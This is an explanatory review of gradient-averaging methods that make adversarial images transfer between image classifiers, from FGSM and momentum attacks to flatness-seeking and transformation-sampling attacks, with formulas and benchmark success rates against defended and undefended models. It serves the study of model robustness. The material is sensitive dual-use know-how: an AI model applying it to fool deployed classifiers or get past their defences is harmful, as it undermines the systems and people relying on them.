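# Averaging over priors and transformed inputs to make adversarial examples transfer between models

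## What is a transferable adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "washer". A faint pattern added across the pixels can change that label while a person notices little or nothing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed such pictures and pointed a phone running a classifier app at them. The app recognised the clean print of a washer but misclassified the altered prints, even though the researchers had made them without using the app's model.

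That last detail is an instance of transferability, the degree to which examples crafted on one model also fool others. The attacker crafts the example on a model they can inspect, called the surrogate, to fool another model, called the victim. White-box access to a model means seeing all of it, including its weights and gradients, while black-box access means seeing at most its outputs. Some black-box attacks send the victim many queries and learn from its outputs. A transfer attack sends no such queries, because the attacker crafts the image entirely on the surrogate before presenting it to the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs a label the attacker chose.

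An adversarial example tuned closely to one network often has no effect on another, and researchers have spent most of a decade trying to make transfer more reliable. One family of methods averages gradients over randomly altered images, over many versions of the model's weights or over a spread of perturbations, instead of following one model's gradient at one image. The attacker hopes that what remains after averaging is common to many models.

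### Why small changes are enough

In this literature, attackers have a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they may make to any pixel value. This means $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $x^{adv}$ the altered one. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows each value to rise or fall by at most 16. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and typically nearly all of them do. Kurakin and his co-authors kept to 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

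*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 16/255, the shift is about 94. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels and would typically shift the output by about 0.24. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to work.

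Goodfellow and colleagues also use linearity to explain transfer. The direction of a change to the input matters more than the exact point it reaches, and models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. They tested this by crafting examples on a deep network for handwritten digits and showing them to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models erred, the two models gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a third model of a markedly less linear type. They conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

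### Three gradient attacks

The attacker finds a harmful direction using the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. Unlike training, which changes the model's weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The attack gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate, which together count as one gradient evaluation.

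Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $y$ the true label and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large one.

One big step is accurate only if the loss is close to linear all the way to the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step at a smaller size α, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

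$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping function pulls any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ and steps along its sign:

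$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The total starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. At μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. Dong and colleagues found the best transfer near μ = 1.

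An invented image of three pixel values shows the difference. The budget is 16, the small step is 1.6 and μ is 1.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 45 | 250 |
| First gradient | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| After FGSM | 136 | 29 | 255 |
| After step 1 of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM | 121.6 | 43.4 | 251.6 |
| Second gradient | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| After step 2 of I-FGSM | 123.2 | 45.0 | 253.2 |
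| Running total $g$ in MI-FGSM | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| After step 2 of MI-FGSM | 123.2 | 41.8 | 253.2 |

FGSM would raise pixel C to 266, so clipping limits it to 255. Pixel B's gradient changes sign between the two steps, so I-FGSM lowers the pixel and then returns it to its starting value. In MI-FGSM, the scaled gradients for pixel B are −0.3 and +0.1. Their total is still negative, so the second step lowers the pixel again.

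Dong and colleagues measured this steadiness on real images and found that successive changes point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. They offered two possible explanations for why this helps. A steadier path may avoid small regions of error peculiar to the surrogate. Or the total change may transfer better just because it is larger, since pixels that stop reversing end up nearer the edge of the budget.

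### How large the gap is

Papers have used different surrogates, victims and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The most useful common benchmark is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026), for which Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than a hundred attacks under shared settings. They used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The usual surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The budget is 16/255, and untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255.

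Wang and colleagues test each example on thirteen models. Eight are standard: the surrogate itself, three more convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Vision transformers are a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate. The other five models are defences. One is trained on adversarial examples, and the rest clean the image or add noise to weaken the perturbation. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies.

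| Success rate, % | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Average of all 13 models | 30.3 | 27.7 | 38.3 |
| Average without the surrogate | 28.7 | 21.7 | 33.1 |

I-FGSM fools its own surrogate on 99.6% of the images and ViT on 7.5%. The published averages slightly overstate transfer because they include the surrogate. Without it, the average success rate falls from 27.7% to 21.7% for I-FGSM and from 38.3% to 33.1% for MI-FGSM.

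The comparison with FGSM is more surprising. I-FGSM uses ten times the computation and almost always succeeds on the surrogate, ResNet-50, where the one-step FGSM attack fails about half the time. Yet FGSM beats I-FGSM on all twelve other models.

These success rates depend on which images are counted, which is one of several reasons they can mislead. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate that counts only the images that first fooled the surrogate. The choice hardly matters for I-FGSM, but for FGSM the fooling rate excludes half the images.

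### The analogy with overfitting

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that do not recur in new data, so it does well on the training data and badly elsewhere. Dong and colleagues proposed that attacks overfit in the same way, with the attacker "training" an image on the surrogate. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out the analogy in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The pixels of the adversarial example correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data and the victims to the test data, so transfer corresponds to generalisation.

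On this view FGSM underfits and I-FGSM overfits, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the same diagnosis. The best direct evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who crafted examples on Inception-v3 and varied the number of steps from one to ten. As the steps increased, I-FGSM's success rate on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed level. The fall resembles the way test accuracy can drop when a model is trained too long.

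The analogy with overfitting has suggested remedies. Practitioners reduce overfitting with better optimisers and with more data, or altered copies of the data they have. Lin and colleagues applied both ideas to adversarial examples, treating momentum-like methods as the better optimisers and attacking several models at once as the equivalent of more data. They argued that when only one model is available, feeding it altered copies of the image acts like attacking several models.

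### Averages, priors and posteriors

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the analogy into formulas. Suppose that classifiers come from some distribution over weights θ. An example that transfers well has a high expected loss over that distribution, but an attacker can only average over the $N$ models to hand:

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_{\theta_i}(x), y)$$

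The attacker maximises $L_E$ and hopes for a high $L_P$. Yao and colleagues proved that the $L_P$ of the example found is below the best possible $L_P$ by at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$. An attack on one surrogate has $N = 1$, which is like training on a single data point.

The second formula is a Monte Carlo average, which estimates an expected value from random draws. A coin can illustrate how this relates to the terms "prior" and "posterior", which recur in this literature. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and both seem equally likely before anyone tosses it. Those even odds are the prior. If two tosses then come up heads, which happens more often with the loaded coin, the odds shift to about 31% fair and 69% loaded. This updated distribution is the posterior. The chance of heads on the next toss is the average over both cases, weighted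 by the posterior, which is 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.75, or about 0.67. With millions of possible weight settings, the sum is too long to write out, so one draws a manageable number of settings from the posterior and averages over those. If the draws are independent, using four times as many halves the typical error.

Attacks that average do this with gradients instead of coin tosses. Some sample from a distribution that the attacker fixed in advance, such as a range of image sizes, which is similar to a prior. Others first fit the distribution to data, such as a distribution over model weights that suit a training set, which is closer to a posterior.

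### Where the analogy is loose

Ordinary learning theory assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, point out that surrogates and victims generally break this assumption. For example, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT victim may have learned from the same photographs, but they differ in architecture and training method, so the victim is not another draw from the surrogate's distribution. Zheng and colleagues warn that standard guarantees can mislead when applied to such pairs. The benchmark results are consistent with this. Under I-FGSM, the three other convolutional networks err on 17.7% to 36.5% of the images, and the four transformers on 7.5% to 15.7%.

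Theory also usually assumes that samples are independent. Surrogates that share a training set are not, and a tenth model that resembles the first nine adds little. Yao and colleagues had to drop the independence assumption to prove their results, and their bound on the gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ gets looser as the surrogates become more dependent.

Longer optimisation does not always mean more overfitting. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports an attack on Inception-v3 that combined momentum with randomly resized images and a smoothed gradient. Increasing the number of steps from ten to fifty raised its success rate on undefended victim models by 6.9% on average. The decline that Dong and colleagues saw therefore seems to come from plain I-FGSM, which follows one model's gradient at one image, rather than from taking many steps.

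## What does averaging the attack gradient do?

An averaging attack maximises an expected loss instead of the loss of one image on one model. Let $t$ be something the attacker draws at random from a sampling distribution $p$, and let $\ell_t(x)$ be the loss of image $x$ under that draw. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker looks for the image with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}\big[\ell_t(x^{adv})\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_{t_i}(x^{adv})$$

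Usually $t$ is a change to the image, such as a random resize, and $\ell_t(x)$ is $L(f(t(x)), y)$. $t$ can also be small pixel noise or a set of weights for the surrogate.

At each step the attacker draws $N$ samples, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the result estimates the gradient of the expected loss. When $t$ changes the image, the chain rule maps each gradient back to the pixels of the original image. For example, if a copy is shifted two pixels to the right, its gradient is shifted two pixels to the left before averaging. The rest of the step is usually the same as in MI-FGSM.

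### Expectation over Transformation

The objective comes from work on a different problem. Adversarial images often stopped working when photographed from a new angle or in new light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) proposed including those changes in the optimisation, a method they called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They chose a distribution of rotations, rescalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise, and maximised the expected log-probability of a target label over that distribution, drawing new transformations at every step. A penalty kept the transformed adversarial image close to the transformed original.

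On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target labels, the classifier gave the target label for an average of 96.4% of fresh random transformations. The researchers then treated the rendering of a textured 3D object as another transformation and printed a turtle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Athalye and colleagues averaged over different views of an image to attack a single Inception-v3 whose gradients they could compute. In a transfer attack, the victim is a different model, which usually receives the image untransformed. EOT itself doesn't guarantee that an example that still fools one network after rotation will also fool another. They also noticed that a wider distribution of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation, and this applies to transfer attacks too. An attacker with a fixed perturbation limit therefore gives up some loss on each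 transformed copy to do well on all of them.

Researchers have offered three explanations for why the same average helps against a model the attacker has never seen: averaging cancels noise, it imitates a collection of models, and it leads to broad peaks of the loss. These explanations are compatible, and one attack may benefit from all three effects.

### Averaging as noise cancellation

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) compares an iterative attack to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. Each step of stochastic gradient descent follows a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and training methods that reduce this noise converge faster. Wang and He hoped that a similar correction would make attacks transfer better.

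I-FGSM contains no randomness, so "noise" here means the way a deep network's gradient can change between nearly identical images. If these fluctuations are independent from one sampled point to the next, averaging shrinks them like any other Monte Carlo error. Random image transformations also add noise. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues list averaging over several copies as the remedy.

Noise cannot be the only problem. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran extra attack rounds close to the clean image and stored their gradients in the momentum before starting the main attack. One extra round raised transfer noticeably, and the benefit levelled off after about five. They infer that gradients near the clean image transfer well and that later ones increasingly fit the surrogate. If so, averaging many late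 gradients would reduce noise but still give a direction that suits the surrogate rather than the target model.

### Transformed copies as extra models

The expression $f(t(x))$ can be read as the surrogate $f$ applied to a transformed image, or as a new model, made of $t$ followed by $f$, applied to the original image. On the second reading, averaging over transformations is the same as attacking an ensemble, and the expected loss has the same form as the $L_P$ of Yao and colleagues. This formalizes Lin and colleagues' suggestion that altered copies of an image can stand in for extra models. Guo and colleagues classify one attack of this kind, which alters the image's frequencies, as "model augmentation".

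If $t$ damages the image so badly that $f$ no longer recognises it, the combined model is a poor classifier and its gradient has little in common with that of any competent victim. If $t$ barely changes the image, the combined model is almost the same as $f$ and adds little to the ensemble. All the combined models use the same weights, so they share the surrogate's mistakes however varied the transformations are.

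### A worked example

An invented calculation shows how far noise cancellation alone can go. Suppose that the gradient from one copy is the sum of three orthogonal parts. One part, with squared length 1, is common to the surrogate and its victims. Another, also with squared length 1, is specific to the surrogate. The last has squared length 9 and varies at random from copy to copy. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the shared direction measures how well the attacker is aiming, with 1 for perfect aim and 0 for none. For $M$ surrogates with $N$ copies each, it is about

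$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1}{M} + \dfrac{9}{MN}}}$$

| Surrogates | Copies per surrogate | Gradient evaluations | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.77 |

The first few copies raise the cosine most. With one surrogate it never exceeds 0.71, because averaging can't remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate and the same in every copy. Spreading 20 evaluations over four surrogates gives a higher cosine than any number of copies on one. Momentum has some of the same effect because it combines gradients across steps. If the gradient's fixed parts did not change between steps, the sum of ten single-copy gradients would have a cosine of 0.59.

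The sizes 1, 1 and 9 are illustrative, not measured. The calculation assumes that the shared part is identical in all copies, that the random parts are independent with a mean of zero, and that the four surrogate-specific parts are unrelated and equal in size. Real surrogates often learn from the same photographs, so 0.77 is optimistic. The ceiling of 0.71 may be too low for strong image transformations, which can also alter the surrogate-specific part. A cosine does not translate directly into an attack success rate, because the attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves to a new image after each step.

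### Averaging and flat maxima

The example concerns the direction of a single step. Averaging also changes which image the attack ends at. Suppose the attacker adds small Gaussian noise $e$ to the image, independently for each pixel value, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Write $L(x)$ for the surrogate's loss on $x$, $g$ for its gradient and $H$ for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Near $x$,

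$$L(x+e) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}He$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. The last term is a sum of products $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}e_ie_j$. For two different pixel values the product $e_ie_j$ averages to zero, and for a single one $e_i^2$ averages to $s^2$. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains, and its sum is the trace:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+e)] \approx L(x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

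At a peak the loss curves downwards, so the trace is negative and the average is lower than the peak. Averaging lowers sharper peaks more. If $s = 0.1$, then $s^2/2 = 0.005$, so a narrow peak with a loss of 6 and a trace of −800 averages 2, while a broad peak with a loss of 5 and a trace of −100 averages 4.5. An attacker who maximises the average instead of the plain loss therefore picks the broad peak over the narrow one.

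The approximation holds for a smooth loss and small noise. Published attacks sample much more widely. Some draw noise uniformly from −3ε to 3ε, where ε is the attack budget. This moves a typical pixel by about 1.7ε, although the attacker may move it only ε from the original. At such distances the formula gives the tendency but is a poor guide to its size.

A broad peak might transfer better because a victim's loss could have similar peaks to the surrogate's in slightly different places. A small shift takes the image off a narrow peak but leaves it on a broad one. The idea comes from research on training, where flat minima of the training loss often accompany good results on new data. Zheng and colleagues derived a bound on an example's failure against victims. Its main terms are the example's loss on the surrogates, the sharpness of that loss around the example, and the discrepancy between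 surrogates and victims. Flatness reduces only the sharpness term, so a flat peak on the surrogate doesn't help if the victim's loss has no peak nearby.

### Attacks that sample nearby points

Several attacks apply the general objective in its simplest form, with $t$ as noise around the current image.

*Variance tuning* is the method that Wang and He built on their comparison with training. The attacker samples 20 points uniformly within 1.5ε of the current image and computes

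$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(x+e_i) - \nabla L(x)$$

This "gradient variance" is a vector, the neighbours' average gradient minus the gradient at the image itself, and not a variance in the statistical sense. At the next step the attacker adds it to the new gradient before updating the momentum. The sum equals the neighbours' average from the previous step plus the change in the plain gradient since then, so the update is mostly a neighbourhood average that is one step old. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Wang and He raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4 and from 35.7% to 60.2% on ResNet-101.

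*Penalising gradient norm* (PGN) aims at flatness directly. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract from the loss a penalty λ times the length of the gradient near the image, because a short gradient means nearly level ground. The derivative of that penalty involves the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for an image. But the attacker needs only the Hessian's effect along one direction, and two gradients are enough to estimate that. They take a random neighbour with gradient $g'$, move a short distance α downhill from it and compute the gradient $g^*$ there. The derivative of the whole objective is then roughly

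$$(1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*, \qquad \delta = \lambda/\alpha$$

Ge and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which makes this an equally weighted average of two gradients. They repeat it for 20 random neighbours within 3ε and average the results. The method was derived as a flatness penalty, but it amounts to averaging the gradient over 40 nearby points.

*Maximin expected flatness* (MEF) began under another name in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024). The attack looks for an image whose neighbours have a high average loss and a small spread of losses. Qiu and colleagues found that the losses of random neighbours soon become so similar that their spread hardly guides the attack. So they first move each neighbour, by at most 0.15ε per pixel, towards a lower value of the objective, and then raise the loss there. Finding the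 direction of that move would normally require computing extra gradients, but they estimate it from gradients saved at the two previous steps. With their published settings, the weight on the spread is only about 0.0006, so in practice MEF is very close to an average over neighbours moved towards lower loss.

The table combines the settings in each method's own paper with success rates from the benchmark, where the surrogate is ResNet-50.

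| | MI-FGSM | Variance tuning | PGN | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling range around the image | None | ±1.5ε | ±3ε | ±2ε |
| Gradient evaluations per step | 1 | 21 | 40 | 20 |
| Success on Inception-v3, % | 37.4 | 57.3 | 85.5 | 91.4 |
| Success on Swin, % | 28.1 | 53.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| Success on ViT, % | 14.5 | 31.9 | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| Average of all 13 models, % | 38.3 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 77.5 |
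| Average without the surrogate, % | 33.1 | 48.8 | 68.2 | 75.7 |

Variance tuning and MEF use almost the same number of gradients, but their averages differ by about 25 points, so the number of samples cannot explain the gap. The attacks differ in how far away they sample, whether they use current or previous neighbours, and whether they first move the neighbours toward lower loss.

### Is flatness the reason?

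Qiu and colleagues measured both flatness and transfer for nine attacks, using 100 images and two surrogates. They sampled 100 points around each adversarial example and recorded the spread of the losses and the average slope. Attacks tended to transfer better when the loss around their examples was flatter, with reported rank correlations from −0.87 to −1. Recalculating the correlations from the published values gives −0.87 to −0.95, which is still strong.

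Nine attacks are a small sample, however, and the newer ones differ from the older ones in much more than flatness. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), an earlier attack that searches for the lowest loss near the current image and raises it, is a clear exception. On ResNet-50, its examples are flatter than PGN's by average slope (0.065 against 0.100), yet they fool fewer victims on average (79.6% against 89.4%). Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the link is underdeveloped.

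The loss must be high as well as flat. A clean photograph that the surrogate classifies with near-certainty can lie in a very flat region, but the loss there is close to zero and the attack has achieved nothing. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes the general point that an attacker seeking flat maxima must also keep the loss high, and calls this a significant challenge.

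Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that the usual measures of flatness can make a bad location look good. Zeroth-order flatness, which is RAP's criterion, depends on how much the loss changes within a given radius, while first-order flatness, which is PGN's, depends on how large the gradient becomes within that radius. A search for small loss differences can get stuck if its radius or steps are too small. A search for small gradients, they argue, can settle in a flat region close to a steep one. They call this deceptive flatness and suggest that it may arise where the loss function saturates.

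Their attack combines both measures and beats PGN in most of their comparisons. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raises the success rate from 90.5% to 95.2% on Inception-v4 and from 50.7% to 56.7% on a ViT. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain on the same ViT is only one percentage point.

These results are weak evidence for deceptive flatness itself. The attack computes four gradients per neighbour, while PGN computes two. The combined objective also worked poorly at first, because its gradient changed direction in the later steps. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding the three extra neighbours' gradients to the update, and success rates rose sharply. In the final version, the weight on the flatness terms is about 0.003, so the update is almost exactly a sum of four nearby gradients. The attack may well escape deceptive regions, but averaging over more nearby points could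 produce the same gain even if those regions played no part.

The rankings also differ between papers. In this paper's tests, the 2024 version of MEF fools Inception-v4 on 82.5% of images, well behind PGN. Qiu and colleagues reported 91.2% for the same surrogate and victim, which put MEF slightly ahead of PGN.

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, raise the related objection that an attack may flatten the loss around the lowest point near the image but leave it steep on the way there. They therefore average the loss at five points along the downhill line from each neighbour. This raises the average success rate for three surrogates by 0.8 to 1.6 points over PGN. Both attacks use five neighbours in this comparison, but the new one needs six gradients per neighbour and PGN needs two. The steepness of the path seems to matter little,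 since the gain is so small even with triple the computation.

A better test would change the flatness penalty and leave the averaging alone. Ge and colleagues came close to this before they developed the full PGN attack. They added the gradient penalty to ordinary attacks, using a single random neighbour at each step. This raised the average success rate on seven victim models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM. The penalty helps, but these gains are much smaller than PGN's 32-point lead over MI-FGSM in the benchmark.

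Most of PGN's advantage appears to come from averaging over a wide neighbourhood, judging by two other attacks in the benchmark. GNP penalises the gradient's length much as PGN does, but without averaging over many neighbours, and it reaches 43.6%, about five points above MI-FGSM. GRA averages the gradients of nearby points and damps pixels whose gradients keep changing sign, with no explicit penalty for sharpness, and it reaches 67.9%, within three points of PGN. The attacks differ in other details, so this is not a controlled experiment. Nor does it refute the flatness explanation, since averaging over a wide neighbourhood favours broad peaks even without a penalty for sharp ones.

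## Which image transformations are sampled, and how well do they work?

Variance tuning, PGN and MEF all sample images by making small changes to individual pixels of the current image. A larger family of attacks samples changes to the whole picture, such as resizing it, darkening it, cutting it into blocks or mixing another picture into it. These attacks differ mainly in what they randomize and how many copies they average over.

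### Resizing and padding

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* introduced the diverse inputs method (DIM), the first attack in this family. Simple transformations can make an adversarial image harmless, so the paper treats transformed copies as hard examples to optimise on. At each step the attacker computes one gradient, using either the unchanged image or a transformed copy with equal probability. To make the copy, the attacker enlarges the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 330, placing the image at a random position.

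DIM therefore averages only across steps, as the perturbation and the momentum build up. The paper names the lack of averaging within a step as a difference from Expectation over Transformation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, random resizing raised the success rate from 14.8% to 35.5% without momentum and from 36.6% to 63.9% with it. The researchers also tried rotating and flipping the image, and found that resizing and padding transferred best.

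At each step, the diversity ensemble method (DEM) averages gradients over several resized copies of the image. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) ran it with enlargement factors of 1.14, 1.27, 1.4, 1.53 and 1.66 in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*. DEM uses more copies than DIM and also larger ones, since DIM's original range stops at about 1.10. Comparing the two attacks therefore can't separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of their size.

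### Shifting the image

The translation-invariant method (TIM) averages over shifted images. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, with neither shift larger than $k$. Each shift has a weight $w_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. The attacker looks for the image with the highest value of

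$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv})\big)$$

where $L(x)$ is again the surrogate's loss on $x$. Computing the gradient of this sum directly takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradient evaluations, or 49 for $k = 3$. Dong and colleagues reduced that to one.

The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the shifted images' gradients, each shifted back:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla L(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

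Now assume that a small shift leaves the gradient almost unchanged, so that $\nabla L(T_{ij}(x)) \approx \nabla L(x)$. Every term then contains the same gradient, moved by a different amount:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla L(x)\big) = W * \nabla L(x)$$

A weighted sum of shifted copies of a picture is a blurred picture. The star stands for convolution, the blurring operation, and $W$ is the grid of weights, or kernel. So the attacker computes the ordinary gradient once, blurs it and carries on as before. The kernel is usually Gaussian, so larger shifts get less weight.

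Suppose the gradient along a row of five pixels is +6, −3, +9, −3, +6, and the kernel gives equal weight to shifts of −1, 0 and 1. Blurring changes the middle three values to +4, +1 and +4. The attacker then raises the second and fourth pixels along with their neighbours instead of lowering them, so the perturbation is smoother.

The assumption is odder than it looks. Dong and colleagues justify it by arguing that convolutional networks are nearly translation-invariant for shifts of up to ten pixels, and they check this by plotting the loss of shifted images. But suppose a network were perfectly invariant, with $L(T_{ij}(x)) = L(x)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides gives

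$$T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla L(T_{ij}(x))\big) = \nabla L(x)$$

If shifting the picture left the loss unchanged, the gradient would move with the picture. Shifting it back would recover the original gradient each time, so the true average would contain no blur. TIM's shortcut is valid only if the gradient stays in place when the picture moves, and a flat loss under shifts is not evidence of that.

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) finds that adversarial perturbations often have poor translation invariance for a given image and model. If moving a perturbation by a few pixels weakens it, spreading each pixel's gradient over its neighbours discards useful information.

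TIM's results are consistent with it acting only as a filter that smooths perturbations. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it lowers MI-FGSM's average success rate on the seven undefended models from 34.3% to 31.1% and raises it on the five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. The largest gain, from 13.3% to 32.3%, is against DiffPure, which uses a generative model to remove the perturbation before classification. Dong and colleagues designed TIM for defended models and argued that it works because defences rely on different regions of the image. Smooth perturbations may also be harder to remove as noise.

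In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that an object's position should not change its class, yet earlier transformation attacks test the model's behaviour at only one position. Their spatial-invariance sampling varies the position, without relying on a blur. Its results depend heavily on the surrogate model, as a later comparison with other attacks using equal computation shows.

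### Brightness, other pictures and frequencies

The scale-invariant method (SIM), from Lin and colleagues' 2019 paper, scales an image's brightness, not its size. At every step, the attacker divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients from the five resulting copies. These factors are fixed rather than randomly sampled. The method assumes that a network recognises a dim picture about as well as a bright one.

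Admix extends SIM by mixing in pictures from other classes. The attacker picks three at random, adds each one separately to the current image at 20% strength, and makes five brightness-scaled copies of every mixture. The loss still uses the original label, so the gradient moves the image away from its true class when traces of another class are present. Without the added pictures, Admix is the same as SIM.

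The spectrum simulation method (SSM) randomly rescales an image's frequencies. The attacker adds Gaussian noise, then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. The attacker then multiplies the strength of each pattern by a separate random factor, typically between 0.5 and 1.5, and converts the result back into pixels. This changes the strongest patterns most, and in photographs those are mostly the broad ones that carry shapes and shading. Ordinary pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so SSM can alter a picture in ways that sampling nearby pixel values almost never would.

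### Changes block by block

Wang, Zhang and Zhang objected that all these attacks apply the same change to the whole image. Darkening a picture uniformly, for example, gives copies that are still very similar to one another. Their structure-invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image at random positions into a three-by-three grid of blocks and applies a separate random change to each block, such as a new brightness or a 180-degree rotation. It averages the gradients of 20 such copies at each step.

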